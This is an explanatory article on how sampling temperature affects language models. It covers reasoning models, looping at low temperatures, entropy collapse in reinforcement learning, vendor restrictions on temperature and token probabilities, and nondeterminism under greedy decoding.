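Developers can also train a model to produce the distribution they want. The ordinary next-token loss is enough for this, because it is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training data, such as those of an unfair coin's flips or of answers to a survey. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) argues that fine-tuning can correct both distributions that are too wide and ones that are too narrow.

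Zhang and colleagues used training of this kind as a benchmark for their own method. Their data came from real conversations in which one person tried to persuade another to donate to Save the Children. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on the replies of the people being persuaded in 739 conversations, then compared the donations it simulated with the real donations in 200 others. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4.1 with verbalised sampling matched the fine-tuned model's distribution of donations, and both came closer to the real distribution than direct requests did. However, verbalised sampling still produced more complex language than people used.

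This training needs examples from the right population and access to the model's weights. Its effect may not carry over to other requests, and later training that rewards single answers could undo it. For story ideas, where nobody knows the right proportions, developers can reward variety itself. Misaki and Akiba describe methods that add a learned measure of diversity to the reward or train the model to prefer good responses it rarely gives.

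Using a base model avoids the narrowing altogether. It suits someone who wants plausible continuations of a text, which it was trained to produce. Asking a tuned model to continue a text doesn't reliably restore that behaviour. But base models are harder to use. Yue and colleagues note that without examples in the prompt they often produce badly formatted or nonsensical replies, so a user has to write a prompt that makes the right kind of text likely and then discard the failures. A base model also reproduces the biases in its training text, such as writers' fondness for "heads", so it is no better than a tuned model for a fair coin toss.

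## What does temperature control in a model that reasons before it answers?

Many recent models write a long reasoning text before they answer. Developers usually train them to do this with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Temperature applies to every token of both the reasoning and the answer. The reasoning usually determines the answer before the model starts writing it, so temperature mostly affects which line of reasoning the model follows.

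### A firm answer after a random argument

Let x be the question, z a reasoning text and a the answer. Then:

p(a | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) × p(a | x, z)

The first factor is the probability that the model writes that reasoning, and the second is the probability of the answer given that reasoning. This is the same kind of mixture as the one for possible worlds, except that the model writes z out, whereas the facts behind a prompt stay hidden.

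Suppose 80% of the reasoning texts that a model writes about a claim support it, and the model then answers "yes" with a probability of 99%. The other 20% reject the claim, and the model then answers "no" with a probability of 99%. The overall probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.01, or 79.4%. The last token's probabilities make the answer look nearly certain in every run, but asking the question 100 times would produce about 79 yeses and 21 noes, much as if the model had sampled its answer without reasoning.

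The answer has an entropy of 0.73 bits before the reasoning starts and 0.08 bits after it ends, so the reasoning removes almost 90% of the uncertainty. Lowering the temperature for the answer alone would therefore change little. Even greedy decoding of the last token would only raise the share of "yes" from 79.4% to 80%.

Lowering the temperature of the reasoning has a much larger effect, but it can favour the less common answer. Suppose the model can approach the question in nine ways. One has a probability of 20% and always leads to "no". The other eight have a probability of 10% each and always lead to "yes".

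| Temperature | "Yes" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85% | 15% |
| 1 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
| 0 | 0% | 100% |

At a temperature of 0.2, the share of "yes" answers falls from 80% to 20%, because a low temperature favors the most likely single approach and the original 80% was spread over eight approaches. A majority vote over many runs at a temperature of 1 would return "yes". In practice, the most likely approach may well be the best one, and a low temperature would then help. This model won't say "probably" at any temperature, because none of its reasoning ends that way. A model trained to weigh both sides could end every reasoning text with "probably", and its runs would then agree.

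### What temperature does to accuracy

An early test found that changing the temperature between 0 and 1 had little effect on accuracy. In *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, Renze and Guven (2024) gave nine models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, 100 multiple-choice questions on subjects such as maths, law and medicine. The models reasoned step by step and answered each question ten times at each temperature, in steps of 0.1. None showed a statistically significant change in accuracy, and neither did GPT-3.5 on a 1,000-question exam (p = 0.40). Above a temperature of 1, GPT-3.5's text quickly became incoherent, and its accuracy reached zero at about 1.6. Renze and Guven recommended a temperature of 0 for solving problems because it makes results easier to reproduce without lowering accuracy.

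This evidence is weaker than it looks because the significance test treats the results at each temperature as if they came from different questions, when the questions were the same. This makes small changes hard to detect. For seven of the nine models the p-value was above 0.95, which would be very unusual if the results had been independent. Most models also became slightly less accurate as the temperature rose, though not significantly.

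Average accuracy can also stay the same while results on individual questions change a lot. On two of the ten subject exams, GPT-3.5's results did differ significantly between temperatures. Renze and Guven attributed this to its ten attempts at each question, which tended to be all correct or all wrong at a temperature of 0 but were mixed at higher temperatures. A model that solves a problem in 60% of its runs at a temperature of 1 will either always or never solve it under greedy decoding, and the gains and losses can cancel out over many problems.

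The models in that study could reason step by step when asked, but most were released before developers began training models to reason at length. For models with that training, low temperatures seem to hurt performance. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) notes that many reasoning models can become substantially more accurate as the temperature rises. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), providers usually suggest temperatures between 0.6 and 1 so that the model explores alternative lines of reasoning and avoids getting stuck. The same paper finds that the effort models put into problems correlates more strongly with human effort when several sampled runs are combined, which also suggests that one greedy run is a poor guide to how a model reasons.

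The best temperature also varies between questions, as the Qwen3-4B experiment described earlier suggests.

### Why low temperatures cause loops

Pipis and colleagues tested nine open reasoning models on problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions. They sampled 20 responses to each problem at six temperatures from 0 to 1. They counted a response as looping if the same run of 30 consecutive units of text appeared in it at least 20 times. Every model looped at low temperatures, and the loops became rarer as the temperature rose.

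Smaller models looped more. Of two Qwen models trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the one with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76% of its responses at low temperature, compared with 37% for the one with 32 billion. Harder problems also caused more loops. With greedy decoding, another small model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 51% of its attempts at the hardest problems and 13% of its attempts at the easiest.

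OpenThinker3-1.5B was trained to imitate the reasoning of a larger model, QwQ-32B. It looped in 30% of its responses, while QwQ-32B looped in only 4%. A perfect imitation would loop as rarely as QwQ-32B, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a major cause of looping.

They propose two ways such errors could lead to loops. The first arises when the next useful step is hard to identify but repeating an earlier step is easy. Suppose the teacher takes the useful step 70% of the time and starts again 30% of the time. If the student can't tell the useful step from four others that look equally plausible, training leads it to divide the 70% between all five, giving each 14%. Starting again still has a 30% probability, so it becomes the most likely single choice.

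| Temperature | Chance of starting again | Average visits before moving on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 1.4 |
| 0.5 | 48% | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 90% | 10 |
| 0 | 100% | never moves on |

To test this, they trained a small network with about 85 million parameters to navigate a graph where one of five paths led to the goal. The training examples were walks that moved one step closer to the goal with probability 0.7 and returned to the start with probability 0.3. The first step onto a path was hard to learn because nothing nearby showed where the path led. With greedy decoding, the network mostly went back and forth between the start and the fork. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of cases, compared with the 20% expected from picking a path at random.

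Raising the temperature shortened the loops but raised accuracy to only about 20%, because the network kept returning to the path it had chosen first. When Pipis and colleagues added walks that sometimes tried a wrong path, accuracy at a temperature of 1 rose to 72%. Even then, the network's walks averaged 67 steps, compared with 25 for a perfect learner, so it escaped the loops through randomness but had not learned the route.

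The second cause needs only small errors in the learned probabilities. In another version of the task, the training walks took each of the five paths with equal probability and went back to the fork to try again after a dead end. The network learned probabilities close to 20% for each path, but it tended to favour the same path every time it returned to the fork. Under greedy decoding, this slight preference decided every choice, and accuracy was 44%. At every positive temperature tested, accuracy was about 99%, and at a temperature of 1 the walks were about as short as those in the training data.

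Changing the training data also solved this problem. When the network was trained on walks that favoured untried paths, it reached the goal every time with greedy decoding. So a model doesn't necessarily need randomness to reason well, and a higher temperature may mainly compensate for flaws in what the model has learned.

Loops also reinforce themselves, as they do in base models. Pipis and colleagues found that each time a passage repeats, reasoning models assign a higher probability to its next word. In their graph task, they produced the same effect by making just one training example in a thousand a loop.

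The graph task is far simpler than real reasoning, but some loops in real reasoning look similar. On one competition problem about pairing up letters, OpenThinker3-1.5B with greedy decoding repeated the same fact about how to sort a pair until it ran out of space. QwQ-32B, also with greedy decoding, made good progress when it took over from just before the loop.

### How reinforcement learning narrows the reasoning

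Reinforcement learning can reduce the variety of a model's reasoning before anyone sets a temperature, which researchers call entropy collapse. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) describes the usual pattern, citing a 2025 paper by Cui and colleagues among others. The entropy of the model's next-token distributions drops early in training and then keeps falling towards zero. The model settles on a few approaches too soon and stops finding new ones, which limits how much it can improve.

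In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the entropy of a model learning to use a search tool fell from about 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 training steps. If these are averages per token in natural-log units, as is common, the total entropy of a 1,000-token reasoning text would fall from about 188 to 70. That still leaves an enormous number of possible texts, so the wording can vary from run to run even after the approach has stopped varying. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) treats token entropy as a direct proxy for the diversity of reasoning paths, which seems too strong because the entropy can come from wording alone.

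The collapse comes from a feedback loop. Training typically compares several responses to the same problem, and a response's advantage is roughly how much better it scored than the average. Training makes the tokens in responses with a positive advantage more likely. Most of those tokens were already likely, or the model would rarely have sampled them, so they gain probability at the expense of the alternatives. The next batch then contains even fewer alternatives to reward. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) supports this account with theory and experiments, finding that tokens with positive advantages are the main drivers of the collapse. It also identifies three things that affect the entropy:

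- the limit on how far one update can change a token's probability
- the use of responses from an earlier version of the model
- the variety of the training problems

*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) describes raising the sampling temperature as a common remedy for falling entropy. If a model gives one token 99% and another 1%, a temperature of 1.2 raises the second token's share to about 2%, so training has about twice as many chances to reward it. The same paper criticises Cui and colleagues' method of controlling entropy, arguing that it relies on an unrealistic assumption and may penalise tokens that are useful for exploration. Researchers agree that entropy tends to fall but disagree about how best to prevent it.

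For the claim with an 80% probability, rewarding right answers favours a model whose reasoning always ends in "yes". Once training has produced such a model, repeated runs all agree and no longer reveal any doubt. Consistent with this, *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* also finds that models with more severe entropy collapse are worse calibrated.

### Which models still accept a temperature

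Google, Anthropic and OpenAI have all restricted temperature on recent models. Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* strongly recommends keeping temperature at its default of 1.0. It says the model's reasoning works best at this setting, and that lower temperatures may cause looping or worse performance, particularly on complex maths and reasoning tasks. This matches what Pipis and colleagues found in open models.

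According to software developer Vincent Schmalbach's summary of Google's migration guide, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite accept requests that set temperature, top-p or top-k but ignore the values, and future Gemini generations will return an error for such requests. A developer who sets the temperature to 0 on Gemini 3.6 Flash therefore gets ordinary replies, with no sign that the setting was ignored.

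Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 states that setting temperature, top-p or top-k to a non-default value returns an error, as it already did on Claude Opus 4.7. The guide's entry on these settings, as of August 2026, gives no reason.

OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove temperature, top-p and requests for token probabilities unless reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons, is "none". The same restriction applied to some earlier models. A user on OpenAI's developer forum reports, in *New Responses reasoning.content, reasoning.mode, prompt_cache_options not documented by rejecting models*, that GPT-5.4 accepts a temperature by default and GPT-5.5 does not, because their default reasoning efforts differ.

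Developers can't turn reasoning off on GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, so they can't set a temperature. LiteLLM, which makes software for connecting to many companies' models, also warns that OpenAI rejects requests to GPT-6 Astra that include one. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November 2026, and its guide to reasoning models says that they also reject a reasoning effort of "none". If the rule from *Using GPT-6* still applies to them, they don't accept a temperature either.

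| Models | Effect of setting a different temperature | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | Works, but Google advises against it | Looping and worse performance below 1.0 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | None | None in Schmalbach's summary |
| Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 5 | Error | None in the guide's entry |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Works only with reasoning off | None in the guide's entry |
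| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not supported | None in the guide's entry |

Anthropic and OpenAI may have the same reason as Google, but this is a guess. Loops in long reasoning are unlikely to be Anthropic's only reason, because Claude Opus 4.7 rejects these settings even though it doesn't reason unless a developer asks it to. Companies may also restrict temperature because reinforcement learning rewards text sampled at a particular temperature, so they can't be sure how well the model works at any other. Hiding token probabilities might also make it harder for competitors to copy a model.

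### What researchers lose

Nobody outside these companies can repeat Renze and Guven's experiment on Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, or raise the temperature to see which alternatives a model nearly chose, as janus did with text-davinci-002. Methods that calculate confidence from token probabilities, such as Dixon's, don't work on a model that doesn't return them. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, another discussion on OpenAI's forum, developers report an error message saying that reasoning models do not support logprobs.

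Losing access to token probabilities may matter less for measuring confidence than it seems. The probability of the final token is p(a | x, z), which is close to 1 whenever the reasoning has settled the answer. Researchers want p(a | x), and calculating it exactly would require summing over every reasoning text the model could write. Even with all the token probabilities, they would have to estimate it by running the model many times, which they can still do at the default settings.

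Asking the same question many times is expensive, though. OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens and says a model may use from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them on a problem. At 10,000 tokens per run, asking a question 100 times would take a million tokens. The results also apply only to the company's settings. Someone who doesn't know whether those settings include truncation can't work back from the results to the model's own probabilities.

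OpenAI also doesn't return the text of the reasoning, so a researcher can't check whether two runs with the same answer reached it the same way. Developers using Claude Opus 5 can ask for a summary of the reasoning. Open-weight models have none of these restrictions, but results from them may not carry over to the leading closed models.

### Why temperature 0 doesn't guarantee identical output

Greedy decoding often gives different replies to the same prompt, even on services that accept a temperature of 0, although in theory the reply should always be the same. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, explains why and demonstrates a fix.

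The underlying cause is rounding. Computers store most numbers in a model to a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A difference like this in a logit can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

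Rounding alone doesn't explain why the order would change between runs. Thinking Machines Lab argues that the calculations a language model uses to generate text normally add their numbers in a fixed order. Repeating the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip gave exactly the same result each time. The lab therefore mostly rejects the explanation many engineers give, which is that chips do many calculations in parallel and may finish them in an unpredictable order.

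The order changes with the number of requests, because a server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its software divides up the sums differently for different batch sizes to keep the chip busy. A user's reply can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at that moment, although nothing from their prompts gets into it.

To see how much this matters, the lab asked a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at a temperature of 0, with reasoning off. The model produced 80 different texts of 1,000 tokens each, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

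The first difference was harmless here, but a long reasoning text gives small differences more chances to change the answer. If one token in 10,000 were close enough to a tie for rounding to change it, about 63% of 10,000-token reasoning texts would contain at least one such change, and everything after it could differ, including the answer. In the example with nine approaches, the leading approach is twice as likely as any other, so rounding would almost never change the first step, but real reasoning has thousands of later steps that it could change.

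The lab's fix is to add numbers in the same order whatever the size of the batch. For example, the software always splits 1,000 items into three blocks of 256 and one of 232, rather than into however many equal parts would keep the chip busy. With this change, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical, but the model was slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with the first version of the fix and 42 with an improved version. The company running the server has to make this change, so someone who uses a model over the internet can't.

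Rounding differences can also disrupt reinforcement learning, because the software that generates responses and the software that trains the model may calculate slightly different probabilities for the same text. The model then learns from responses drawn from a slightly different distribution than its own. In one of the lab's experiments on maths problems, the reward collapsed partway through training when the lab didn't correct for this mismatch. Training went smoothly when the two programs gave identical results, and also when the lab kept the mismatch but applied a standard statistical correction.
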